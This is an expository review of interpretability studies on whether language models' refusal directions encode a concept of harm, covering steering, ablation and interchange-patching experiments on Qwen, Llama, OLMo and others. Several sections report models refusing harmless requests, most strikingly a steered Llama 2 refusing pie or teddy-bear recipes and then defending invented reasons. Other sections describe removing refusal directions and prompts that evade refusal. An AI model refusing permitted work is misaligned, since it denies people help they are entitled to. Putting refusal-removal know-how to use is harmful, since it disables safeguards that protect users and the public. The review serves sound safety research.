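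Qwen2 normally answered "No" on harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted its answers to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction shifted the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction represents the concept of harm, while the refusal direction mainly carries surface-level signals for refusing.

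They also compared harmfulness directions from different categories of risk. On requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's own direction made Qwen2 answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect, but the one for political campaigning produced "No" only 32% of the time, and the average over all categories did so 52% of the time. The model's judgement therefore depends on fairly specific representations of harm, which a single harmfulness direction only partly captures.

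The researchers adapted the wording of the question for each model because some models responded to the original request instead of the question. On Qwen2, the pattern held when they asked instead whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards. They asked Llama 3 whether complying with the request would be harmful. This is close to asking whether the model should refuse, so it separates harm from refusal less cleanly.

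### "No" is also a word for refusing

The weakness of the reply-inversion task is that "No", one of its two allowed answers, is also a natural way to begin a refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) measures refusal by comparing two lists of opening words. It counts "No" as a refusal opener and "Certainly", the task's other allowed answer, as a compliance opener. A direction that only favored refusal words would keep the answer at "No" regardless of its effect on the model's judgement of harm.

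A simple model of the answer shows how much this matters. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the model's preference for "Certainly" over "No" when a researcher steers it:

$$\Delta = c\,\delta_{\text{harm}} - w\,\delta_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{harm}}$ and $\delta_{\text{refusal}}$ are the amounts by which steering raises the harm value and the refusal value. The positive weights $c$ and $w$ set how strongly each value affects the choice of word. The experiment measures only the total effect, so a larger push toward "No" could mask an increase in the harm value.

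One result suggests that steering does push the model toward particular words. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction on harmless requests, Qwen2 tended to answer "Certainly", which in this task means that the request could cause harm. If the direction carried only a belief in harm, subtracting it should have made the requests seem even safer. The effect on wording must therefore have outweighed any effect on judged harm, though $\delta_{\text{harm}}$ could still have been nonzero for the refusal direction.

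The same reasoning strengthens the result for the harmfulness direction. If that direction also raises the refusal value, it pushes the answer toward "No". Qwen2's answer still shifted to "Certainly", so a preference for refusal words can't explain the change.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when added only before the question. These tokens included the closing template tokens, so the refusal direction could act right where the model generates its first word.

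That near-zero effect is arguably the fairer comparison, since the refusal direction left the verdict almost unchanged at the same tokens where the other direction changed it. But Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model processes refusal only after it reaches particular later tokens. If the refusal direction has no effect at the request's tokens, its failure to change the verdict there is little evidence of what it represents where it is active.

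A better version of the task would use neutral answers, such as the letters A and B, and swap their meanings between trials. The weight $w$ would then be close to zero, and any change in the answers would reflect a change in the model's judgment of harm.

### Replications with mixed results

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness part of the task on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and, in a first test, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. He then tested Llama again, comparing the harm direction with a random direction of equal size. This time the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly toward "safe". He therefore bases the causal claim only on Qwen.

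The strength of the steering seems to matter a lot. Earlier steering with the raw difference in means had no detectable effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the vector's size. Strong enough steering in almost any direction can change a one-word answer, so a flipped answer is evidence about the model's judgement of harm only if other vectors of the same size don't also flip it.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, provide a partial control of this kind. For each of 11 risk categories, they built 100 pairs of prompts that closely match in topic and form but differ in intent. One pair asks for a plan to grow cannabis secretly indoors and a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes in the same way. From these pairs, they computed a harm direction $v_c$ for each category and a general harm direction $v_g$ from a set covering all the categories.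 They then removed the general part:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. The remainder $\tilde{v}_c$, which they call the category residual, is at a right angle to general harm.

In the reply-inversion task, each residual was added only to the tokens of a harmless request, not to those of the question. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content raised the rate of "Certainly" the most. Several other residuals had little or no effect. The order of the categories was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

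Park and colleagues didn't use random directions as a control in this experiment, though they did in another. But within each model they added all 11 residuals at the same size, so size can't explain why only some changed the verdict. Generic damage also seems unlikely to affect the same categories in three separately trained models. These results make it more likely that steering can change a model's judgment of harm, including in a Llama model, but the general harm direction still failed in Llama 3.1.

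Park and colleagues also measured how often each residual caused refusals when they added it to ordinary harmless requests. Categories that raised harmful verdicts more tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model. Qwen had some striking exceptions:

| Residual added to Qwen2.5 7B | Increase in harmful verdicts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
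| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

With about 100 requests, the refusal counts differ by only about six. The first row matters more, because the model changed its verdict on most requests but refused almost none. On a strict readout view, such a large rise in judged harm should have caused many refusals.

A defender of the readout view could reply that many requests *could* cause harm without deserving a refusal, so a model might sensibly answer "Certainly" to the question and still help. Steering might have raised the harm value enough to change the model's answer but not enough to make it refuse. Testing this would require raising the steering strength gradually and recording when the answer changes and when the model starts to refuse.

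Researchers could measure the model's harm value in later layers after refusal steering, instead of relying on a "Yes" or "No" answer, which the steering can distort. The refusal direction might raise that value despite its low cosine with harm, because later layers can turn one direction into another. In the third experiment, each residual was at a right angle to general harm where the researchers added it, but most residuals made activations in later layers point more toward general harm, and did so more than random directions at the same angle.

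### Judgments after removing refusal

If the model's judgments depend on the refusal direction, removing the direction should impair them. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by removing it from three models and giving them 48 forced-choice questions about right and wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.604 |

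The changes in OLMo and Qwen were within the range produced by removing random directions. Llama answered seven fewer questions correctly, a drop well outside that range, since random removals left its accuracy at about 0.747. Its accuracy also fell by 0.083 at half strength, when it still refused harmful requests as often as before, so the loss of judgment wasn't a side effect of greater compliance.

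The results for OLMo and Qwen are consistent with the claim that judgment doesn't need the refusal direction. They avoid the problem with "No", but they concern moral scenarios, and a model could judge those well and still misjudge whether a request is harmful. In Llama, the direction contains something that moral judgment uses, which could be a shared representation of wrongdoing or a more general ability to choose between two answers.

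Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether intervening on OLMo's moral judgments changes refusal. He removed a direction that separates upcoming approval from upcoming disapproval in those judgments, and the share of harmful requests refused rose from 62% to 74%. All 12 requests that changed went from compliance to refusal, and removing random directions changed none. The model's judgments may therefore feed into refusal, but he notes that the direction could also be part of the refusal mechanism itself. The requests that changed may also have already been close to the border between compliance and refusal.

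### Invented reasons for refusing a pie recipe

When steering makes a model refuse a harmless request, the model often explains why, and the explanation might show whether it now judges the request harmful. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* steered with specific concepts, and the refusals then mentioned those concepts. The examples in *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on Llama 2 7B, are more revealing because the intervention used a more general signal.

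The researchers used 16 requests for help making a harmful object, such as a bomb, and 16 for help making a harmless one, such as a pie. They copied activations from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. Copying the activation at a template token just after the request had a surprising effect in layers 5 to 15. When they did this at layer 9, Llama refused to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item" and added that making food without proper training and equipment could be dangerous.

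They traced much of the effect to six attention heads. Copying only those heads' outputs gave a halfway response, in which Llama offered to help with the pie but ruled out recipes involving drugs or underage labor. Doubling the heads' contribution produced full refusals of many harmless requests:

- It declined to explain how to make a fishing rod because someone might fish without a license.
- It objected that a quilt could be for a drug lord.
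- It refused to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being".

The researchers argue that Llama represents a task separately from its harmfulness. They say the intervention made Llama represent pie-making as harmful while it still represented the request as being about a pie. A commenter on the work saw the reasons Llama gave for refusing as justifications made up after the refusal had begun.

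The teddy bear example supports the commenter's reading. If the intervention had raised the model's estimate of danger, it would be natural for Llama to mention a choking hazard. Calling a teddy bear a living being looks more like an attempt to explain a refusal already under way. But a model that vaguely represented something as wrong could produce the same text, because it would also have to come up with a reason.

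The intervention can't show whether the copied activations contain a harm signal, a refusal signal or both, because harmful objects and refusals occurred together in the original runs. The researchers call the signal a "harmfulness feature", but "refusal feature" fits the experiments equally well. They also found that the signal from the six heads was sufficient to cause refusals but not necessary, because Llama still refused harmful requests without it.

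In a follow-up, they stopped steering Llama after it refused and challenged its logic. Llama generally defended its position, although it now had only the text of the conversation to support the refusal. A model can evidently argue that a harmless request is harmful without any artificial harm signal, so its stated reasons are poor evidence of what it judged beforehand.

Detecting refusals by stock phrases can also mistake a change in wording for a change in refusal. Khindkar and Povarova suppressed the latents linked to questions about the model itself in Gemma 2 9B. Refusals of such questions fell from 100% to 35% when counted by stock phrases. The change was smaller when a language model judged the full replies, with formal refusals falling from 65% to 40% and softer deflections rising from 35% to 50%. Its replies disclosed little more than before suppression. Zhao et al. and Park et al.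 also detect refusals by stock phrases, so some of the changes they report may be changes in wording.

### What steering does to unrelated abilities

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, also affected its other abilities. A switch that controlled only refusal should leave those abilities alone. They collected the latents that were active while the model refused one dangerous request, then chose the one that most reliably raised refusals of unsafe prompts when they held it at a high value.

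The table compares two settings of this latent with two other ways of making the model more cautious. One is a system prompt about safety, and the other forces some attention heads to focus on that prompt. MMLU tests knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
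| Latent held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |

Phi-3 did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so over-refusal can't explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features controlling refusal may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had assumed.

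This is weak evidence against a separate refusal switch. Attention steering uses no refusal latent, yet it increased refusals of unsafe prompts and reduced accuracy about as much as the lower setting did. Much of the accuracy loss could therefore come from forceful intervention in general. Holding a latent at a high value on every token, including those of a math problem, puts the network in states it would rarely reach by itself. Holding unrelated latents at equally disruptive values would show how much of the loss is specific to refusal.

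Even if steering refusal really did change the model's judgement of harm, that wouldn't settle whether refusal directions read out concepts of harm or act as separate switches, because these results concern the effects of setting the refusal value, not what normally sets it. The scores could count against a switch whose only effect is refusal, but the switch view doesn't require refusal to be the only effect.

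At the higher steering setting, Phi-3 lost almost half of its MMLU score. A model this impaired might give a different answer about harm because it can no longer answer questions reliably. Any test of whether refusal steering changes beliefs should therefore include unrelated yes-or-no questions to check for this.

### Prompt form as a hidden ingredient

Even a direction that reliably controls refusal may work partly because of how the researchers phrased their prompts. Foo and Lee tested for this in models that take speech as input, using an audio front end attached to a text language model. They converted 588 harmful prompts to synthetic speech, each paired with a benign prompt from the same domain. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security staff contain it.

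Their measure of refusal is a margin between the two lists of opening words:

$$G = \ln \frac{\sum_{w \in W_{\text{refuse}}} \exp(s_w)}{\sum_{w \in W_{\text{comply}}} \exp(s_w)}$$

where $s_w$ is the model's score for starting its reply with word $w$, and the two sets contain the refusal openers and the compliance openers. A higher $G$ means a stronger lean toward refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the harmful-versus-benign direction at layer 16 lowered the margin on harmful prompts by 7.10, from 6.85 to slightly below zero. Adding the direction to benign prompts raised it by 7.24, while random directions had little effect.

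These numbers are weaker evidence that the direction represents harm than they seem. The benign prompts came from fixed templates, whereas the harmful ones were natural commands, so the direction might partly represent that difference in form. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded benign prompts, the effect of removing it shrank to 1.79, about a quarter of the original.

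Two more controls supported the same conclusion. Removing directions that separated one group of benign prompts from another changed the margin by 0.47 on average. The largest of the eight changes was 1.89, slightly more than the effect of removing the recomputed harm direction. Removing the original direction also lowered the margin by nearly 3 on safe prompts that sound dangerous, compared with about 7 on their unsafe counterparts. Foo and Lee therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal but not specific to harmfulness.

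Harm may still contribute to the effect, even with these controls. The effect was more than twice as large on unsafe prompts as on safe ones, and the recomputed direction still had far more influence than random directions. But the controls do undermine the practice of calling a direction "harm" just because it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and changes refusals. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests from safety benchmarks and many of their harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so their directions could also reflect differences in topic and form. The matched pairs that Park and colleagues used reduce this risk.

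Similar drops in the margin turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in the model Qwen2.5-Omni, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. The opening word therefore only partly predicts the rest of a reply, and the reply-inversion task measures just that word.

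## How much of the model's moral knowledge the refusal decision uses

Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test how much of what a model knows about right and wrong affects its refusals. He concludes that refusal in his main model, OLMo-3 7B, depends on a narrow sense of harm and on little else in the model's moral knowledge.

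### Copying part of one request into another

Suppose a researcher gives a model two matched requests, one for help embezzling from an employer without getting caught and one for help handling the employer's money honestly, and records the activations for both. She then reruns the embezzlement request, replacing the activations at one layer with those from the honest request and letting the later layers run as usual. If the refusal value at the decision position falls, something in the copied activations affected it.

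A full patch copies everything that differs between the two requests, including their wording, their topic and their moral character. To isolate the moral part, the researcher can copy only what lies along $k$ chosen directions. If $x_A$ is the activation from the embezzlement run, $x_B$ is the one from the honest run, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions, the patched activation is

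$$x_A' = x_A + P_k(x_B - x_A)$$

The rest of the activation stays as it was. The transfer coefficient compares the two patches:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change from copying only the } k \text{ directions}}{\text{change from copying everything}}$$

For example, if the full patch lowers the refusal value by 10 and the partial patch lowers it by 3, then $R(k)$ is 0.3.

Reblitz-Richardson computed this coefficient for two values at the decision position, one along the refusal direction and, for comparison, one along the direction for approval or disapproval in moral judgments. If a set of directions transfers a lot to judgment and little to refusal, the model has moral information there that its refusals don't use. Both values are internal to the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often the patches would have changed a reply.

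### Building the moral subspace

The chosen directions came from three datasets: Moral Stories, which contrasts actions in short everyday narratives; Understanding Fables, which concerns the lessons of fables; and ETHICS, a collection of commonsense moral judgments. For each dataset, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation on neutral texts from the average on moral ones. In one illustrative pair, a shopper returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake in the moral text, and counts her change before leaving in the neutral one. The three directions differ enough to span a three-dimensional moral subspace.

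To test wider sets, he also ranked directions by how much the differences between moral and neutral texts vary along them, and kept the top 16. A much wider set would be useless because it would capture almost any direction. When he tried 385, about a tenth of the space's dimensions, random directions fell within the set about as much as the refusal direction did.

### Refusal levels off while judgment keeps rising

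The main experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests and increased $k$ from 1 to 16:

| Directions copied | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Adding moral directions beyond the first three increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal. The effect on refusal stayed close to the 0.33 transferred by copying a single harm direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests. At $k = 16$, the copied directions did not account for about 76% of the full patch's effect on refusal. Copying random directions transferred almost nothing to refusal.

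A single adjustable number fits this pattern well. Reblitz-Richardson models refusal transfer as judgment transfer with a ceiling of 0.25:

$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min\left(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgment}}(k)\right)$$

The fit describes the data more than it tests the mechanism, because three of the four refusal values are nearly equal and a flat line would match those three.

The gap between the two curves is less certain than the table suggests. The paper gives no interval for the gap at each $k$. For its three-dimensional subspace, transfer to judgment exceeds transfer to refusal by an estimated 0.21, but the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether there is one. It relies instead on refusal's interval at $k = 16$, which lies well below the judgment figure of 0.66. But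 this treats 0.66 as exact, when it also has an unknown error.

The two columns also seem to come from different pairs. The paper describes judgment and refusal as responding to the same patches, but according to a note on the results, the judgment figures come from a separate set of "compositional twins", which is why they didn't change when the author added more request pairs. If those twins resemble the stories behind the moral directions more closely than requests for help do, that alone would make the directions transfer more to judgment.

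It is also unclear how much the later directions represent morality. The first of the 16 captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, yet it transfers only 0.05 to judgment. The other 15 raise the captured share to no more than 99% but account for nearly all the transfer. They may represent different kinds of wrongdoing, such as theft and cruelty, or they may partly represent the stories' topics. The control with random directions shows that the transfer doesn't come simply from copying more of the activation. Directions from non-moral differences in topic would be a stronger control.

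### How the verdict changed

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) registered his analysis plans in advance, published his later changes to them, and describes in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* how his conclusion developed. With 11 pairs, he concluded that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace. He based this on one effect exceeding the smallest change the experiment could detect while another didn't, which can happen just because one measurement is noisier. With 23 pairs and a comparison of ratios, he claimed only that the moral subspace transfers less to refusal than the full patch does. The test with increasing $k$ then led to his current conclusion, that refusal levels off at the harm direction's level.

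This record makes the study easier to trust in one respect, because readers can see which claims the author abandoned. They can also see that the headline measure replaced earlier ones that had given different answers, so the replication is the most useful check. He wrote 48 new pairs, and 19 passed the screening used for the original ones. Those 19 alone gave refusal transfers of 0.05, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20. The pattern was similar, but the uncertainty was large enough that the result counted as indeterminate under the registered rule. The figures for 42 pairs combine the two sets.

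This preprint has a single author, and all of its evidence comes from his own research program. He acknowledges that the methods paper lists only the measurement errors he caught, with no estimate of how many he missed.

### Whether the signal is harm

The flat curve by itself shows that refusal doesn't use most of the moral directions, not that the part it does use is harm. For that, Reblitz-Richardson relies on more specific patches, which he ran on the original 23 pairs:

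| Part copied | Change in refusal value | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 | 1.00 |
| Everything outside the three-dimensional moral subspace | −0.0636 | 0.76 |
| Three-dimensional moral subspace | −0.0282 | 0.34 |
| Single harm direction | −0.0261 | 0.31 |
| Moral subspace with the harm direction removed | −0.0133 | 0.16 |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | 0.01 |

The moral subspace and the harm direction have nearly the same effect on refusal, and he concludes that almost all of the subspace's effect is due to harm. But two equal effects can have different sources. Removing harm from the subspace is a more direct test, and it left about half of the subspace's effect. The interval for that remainder excludes zero, but its size is uncertain because it is below 0.0238, the smallest change the experiment was designed to detect. The evidence supports the claim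 that harm accounts for a large part of the subspace's effect on refusal, but not the claim that it accounts for almost all of it.

Copying the harm direction alone reproduces about a third of the full patch's effect, and this share matters more for the dispute about readouts and switches. If refusal were a readout of a single harm value, and this direction measured that value accurately, copying it should reproduce nearly the whole effect. Either the model's concept of harm extends well beyond this direction, or refusal also depends on other cues.

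Reblitz-Richardson tested OLMo on similarly worded requests at five levels of severity. His example runs from planning a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of a crime. OLMo refused about 17% of the harmful requests at the top level, but 62% of another harmful set. He interprets this as what one would expect if refusal responds more to the surface of a harmful request than to the user's intent. The result would fit a narrow readout if OLMo also fails to represent the severe requests as harmful. If OLMo does represent them as harmful and answers anyway, refusal isn't following the concept of harm.

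### When a partial patch misleads

Copying part of an activation can produce states that never occur in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this kind of copying can change a model's output in the expected way through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

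$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher copies the value along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5. This happens because the difference in the first unit has switched on the second, which the network never normally uses, while the third unit hasn't changed. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the patched direction normally carries the signal.

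Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Copying the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. They found the same problem with 100-dimensional subspaces.

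Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that the third unit in the toy network also fails the test, even though it carries the signal. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching along that unit gives an output of 5, but removing the part that cannot affect the output lowers this to 1.8. Failing the test is therefore not reliable evidence that a unit is the wrong one. They also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in the model's preference, because several parts of a network often contribute to the same answer and no single part has to change it alone.

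A partial patch needs support from other evidence whichever side is right about the label, and the OLMo experiment provides some. Reblitz-Richardson took his directions from texts about morality instead of searching for directions that change refusal, so his method did not favor an inactive pathway. The directions also lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues find such patches more reliable because every update at a token position passes through it. The partial patches in OLMo had smaller effects than the full patch, whereas the suspicious patch in GPT-2 had a much larger effect than copying the whole layer.

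Patching one cue at a time can also give misleading results when causes work together. In the toy refusal network with $a = b = 0.5$, refusal requires both harm and an alarming word. Copying only the harm value from a typical harmful request into a harmless one leaves refusal at zero, so the transfer coefficient is 0. Copying only the harm value from the harmless request into the harmful one removes the refusal completely, so the coefficient is 1. The alarming word gives the same two results. A researcher who patched in only one direction would therefore conclude either that neither cue matters or that each one fully accounts for refusal.

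The OLMo results don't show an interaction this strong. The moral subspace accounts for 0.34 of the full effect and the rest of the activation for 0.76, which add up to 1.10. The interval for this total, 0.91 to 1.35, includes 1, the value expected if the two parts contribute independently. The large share outside the moral subspace is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of splitting the activation in two.

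### What could lie outside the moral subspace

Some of the share outside the moral subspace probably represents harm. The moral subspace comes from stories about honesty, greed and everyday conduct, while many refusals concern toxins, malware or weapons. A model could represent a request as dangerous in a way that has little to do with everyday morality. Reblitz-Richardson finds that the harm direction overlaps only moderately with OLMo's moral subspace, and that in GPT-OSS-20B roughly 85% of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace. Lying outside that subspace therefore doesn't make a component non-moral or unrelated to harm.

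More specific concepts of harm could account for another part. A single harm direction averages over many kinds of harmful request, and Park and colleagues found that a category's direction can still change a model's verdicts and refusals after the general part is removed. A direction for fraud could help explain why OLMo refuses an embezzlement request, even if it adds little to the average over toxins, threats and theft. If so, refusal would still be a readout of harm concepts, but of several that neither the moral subspace nor a single harm direction captures well.

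Differences in wording could also explain the remainder. The requests in each pair are worded as similarly as possible, but they still differ. In the examples given, the harmful request contains words like "embezzle" or "dangerous toxin", and the harmless one mentions honesty or safe storage. A full patch copies the traces of these words along with everything else, and on the switch view, those traces could supply most of the refusal signal.

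Identifying which parts of OLMo write the refusal signal doesn't settle which of these possibilities is right. It takes at least 67 attention heads to account for 80% of the attention heads' specific contribution, and the MLP layers supply 38% of the total signal. Reblitz-Richardson examined the ten most influential heads and found none that clearly carries either moral content or harm. Nine of them attend mostly to the request, but what they read there overlaps only weakly with the harm direction. The tenth attends almost entirely to template tokens, so it could be responding to the format or to information about the request that earlier layers moved to those tokens.

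Pairs of requests that differ in only one respect would be more informative. Both requests could contain the word "embezzle", for example, with one asking how to commit the crime and the other how to detect it. If most of the full effect remained when both requests contained the alarming word, wording could not be the main explanation. Enlarging the moral subspace would not help, because the unexplained part may represent neither morality nor harm.

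### The other three models

The pattern in OLMo does not hold in every model that Reblitz-Richardson tested. He ran interchange patching on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as well:

| Model and layer | Transfer to refusal | Judgment minus refusal | Harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.10 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | −0.06 | 0.59 |
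| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral directions transfer about as much to refusal (0.85) as to judgment (0.79), and clearly more than the harm direction does. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content. This would explain why removing Llama's refusal direction also made its moral judgments less accurate.

Harm, at least as measured by a set of four directions, doesn't account for most of what Llama's refusals use. Those four directions overlapped by 0.21 with the moral directions that drive the refusals, whereas moral directions from separate halves of the data overlapped with each other by 0.76. A simple contrast between good and bad is also an unlikely explanation, because four directions that represent positive and negative sentiment overlapped with the moral directions by only 0.24.

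Qwen falls in between, and Reblitz-Richardson classifies it as indeterminate. The interval for its refusal transfer is 0.42 to 0.69, above the 0.38 for harm alone, so its refusals seem to use more than harm. But the gap between judgment and refusal has an interval of −0.04 to 0.25 with only 19 pairs, which is too wide to show whether refusal uses as much of the moral subspace as judgment does.

The second row for OLMo weakens the contrast between models. At layer 12, where he compares OLMo with Llama, the gap between judgment and refusal is 0.10, down from 0.42 at the later layer and slightly smaller than Qwen's. He still describes OLMo as depending mainly on harm at layer 12. The models differ, since OLMo's refusal transfer is still only half of Llama's, but refusal and moral judgment separate sharply only at the later layer.

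The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational, because it doesn't include the patching experiment. Within the model's reasoning, the refusal direction is closer to the harm direction (a cosine of 0.49) than to the part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm (0.13).

### When each model commits to refusing

The choice of layer matters because models seem to commit to refusing at different depths. Reblitz-Richardson tests this by replacing the harmful content of a request with harmless content at successive layers and checking whether the refusal value still falls. When it no longer does, he considers the model committed. Llama's refusal value falls at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, where OLMo's still does. Qwen's also falls at the layer where he measures it, about halfway through the network. GPT-OSS can switch from refusing to complying, or the reverse, while it reasons, although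 the evidence comes from only 7 and 10 requests.

A patch placed after the point of commitment can miss a real cause, because the model has already copied information about the request to the decision position and changing the original has little effect. When Reblitz-Richardson first compared the two models at layer 16, adding harmful content raised Llama's refusal value but removing it did nothing, which suggested that Llama's refusals could be switched on but not off. Most of this difference from OLMo disappeared at layer 12, and he withdrew the claim. "Commitment" is still a rough term for what happens in Llama, since adding harmful content at layer 16 could still raise the refusal value when removing it no longer lowered it.

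He suggests that refusals that use a narrow set of features may remain open to change for longer than refusals that use a broad set. OLMo, GPT-OSS and Llama fit this pattern, but they also differ in size, training data and whether they reason before answering, and any of these differences could explain it. He proposes testing the idea on versions of one model that differ in only one of these respects.

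## When refusal and the judgement of harm disagree

In ordinary use, models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. Researchers can study these mistakes as natural experiments, without steering or patching. If refusal is purely a readout of harm, a model should refuse only what it represents as harmful, so a model that wrongly refuses a question about how to kill the lights should represent that question as harmful.

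### Scoring the mistakes

Zhao and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer, they averaged the activations on harmful requests the model refused, and separately on harmless requests it answered. These two averages served as cluster centers. They then took requests the model had handled wrongly and compared each activation $h$ with the two centers:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

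A positive score means that the activation is closer to the center for refused harmful requests. The requests used to compute the centers were all either harmful and refused or harmless and accepted. In each mistake, the model either accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

At the end of the request, the representations of harmless requests that the models refused were closer on average to those of other harmless requests, and the representations of harmful requests that they answered were closer to those of other harmful ones. At the decision position, the pattern reversed, and these requests grouped by whether the model refused or answered them. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

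To give each request a single number, Zhao and colleagues averaged its scores at the end of the request over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l(h^l)$$

They computed a refusal score the same way at the decision position. In Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had negative harmfulness scores, while many of the harmful requests it answered had positive ones. Some prompts written to avoid refusal lower the refusal score, but the model still represents the request as harmful.

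### What the threshold assumes

Zhao and colleagues take the model to represent a request as harmful if the request scores above zero, meaning that it is closer to the harmful center than to the harmless one. They acknowledge that zero may not be the right threshold, since the clusters probably overlap. The model's threshold for refusing could also be lower than zero. Suppose typical harmful requests score 0.3, typical harmless ones score −0.3, and the model refuses anything above −0.1. If the question about the lights scores −0.05, the researchers would conclude that the model represents it as harmless, but the model would still be refusing it because of its harm score. A negative score on a refused request is therefore compatible with refusal being a readout of harm with a low threshold.

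A different threshold can't explain both kinds of mistake together, though. If refusal depends on a single harm value, every refused request must have a higher value than every answered one, wherever the threshold is. Llama 2's scores are often in the opposite order. Either something besides harm affects its refusals, or the score doesn't measure the harm value that determines refusal. The second explanation is plausible because the score weights all layers equally, including late ones that may come after the layers that determine refusal. The score also depends on everything the requests in a cluster share, such as their style. The over-refused requests came from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and the other requests came from different datasets.

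The averages also hide large differences between models. Zhao and colleagues used the sign of the harmfulness score to classify individual mistakes:

| Model | Refused harmless requests scored as harmless | Answered harmful requests scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In Llama 2, refusal and the harmfulness score disagreed on nearly every mistake. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the models answered had harmless scores. Those mistakes fit the view that refusal reads out a concept of harm, because the model seems to have answered after failing to detect the harm. The refusals of harmless requests are better evidence that other cues affect refusal, since most of those requests had harmless scores in all three models.

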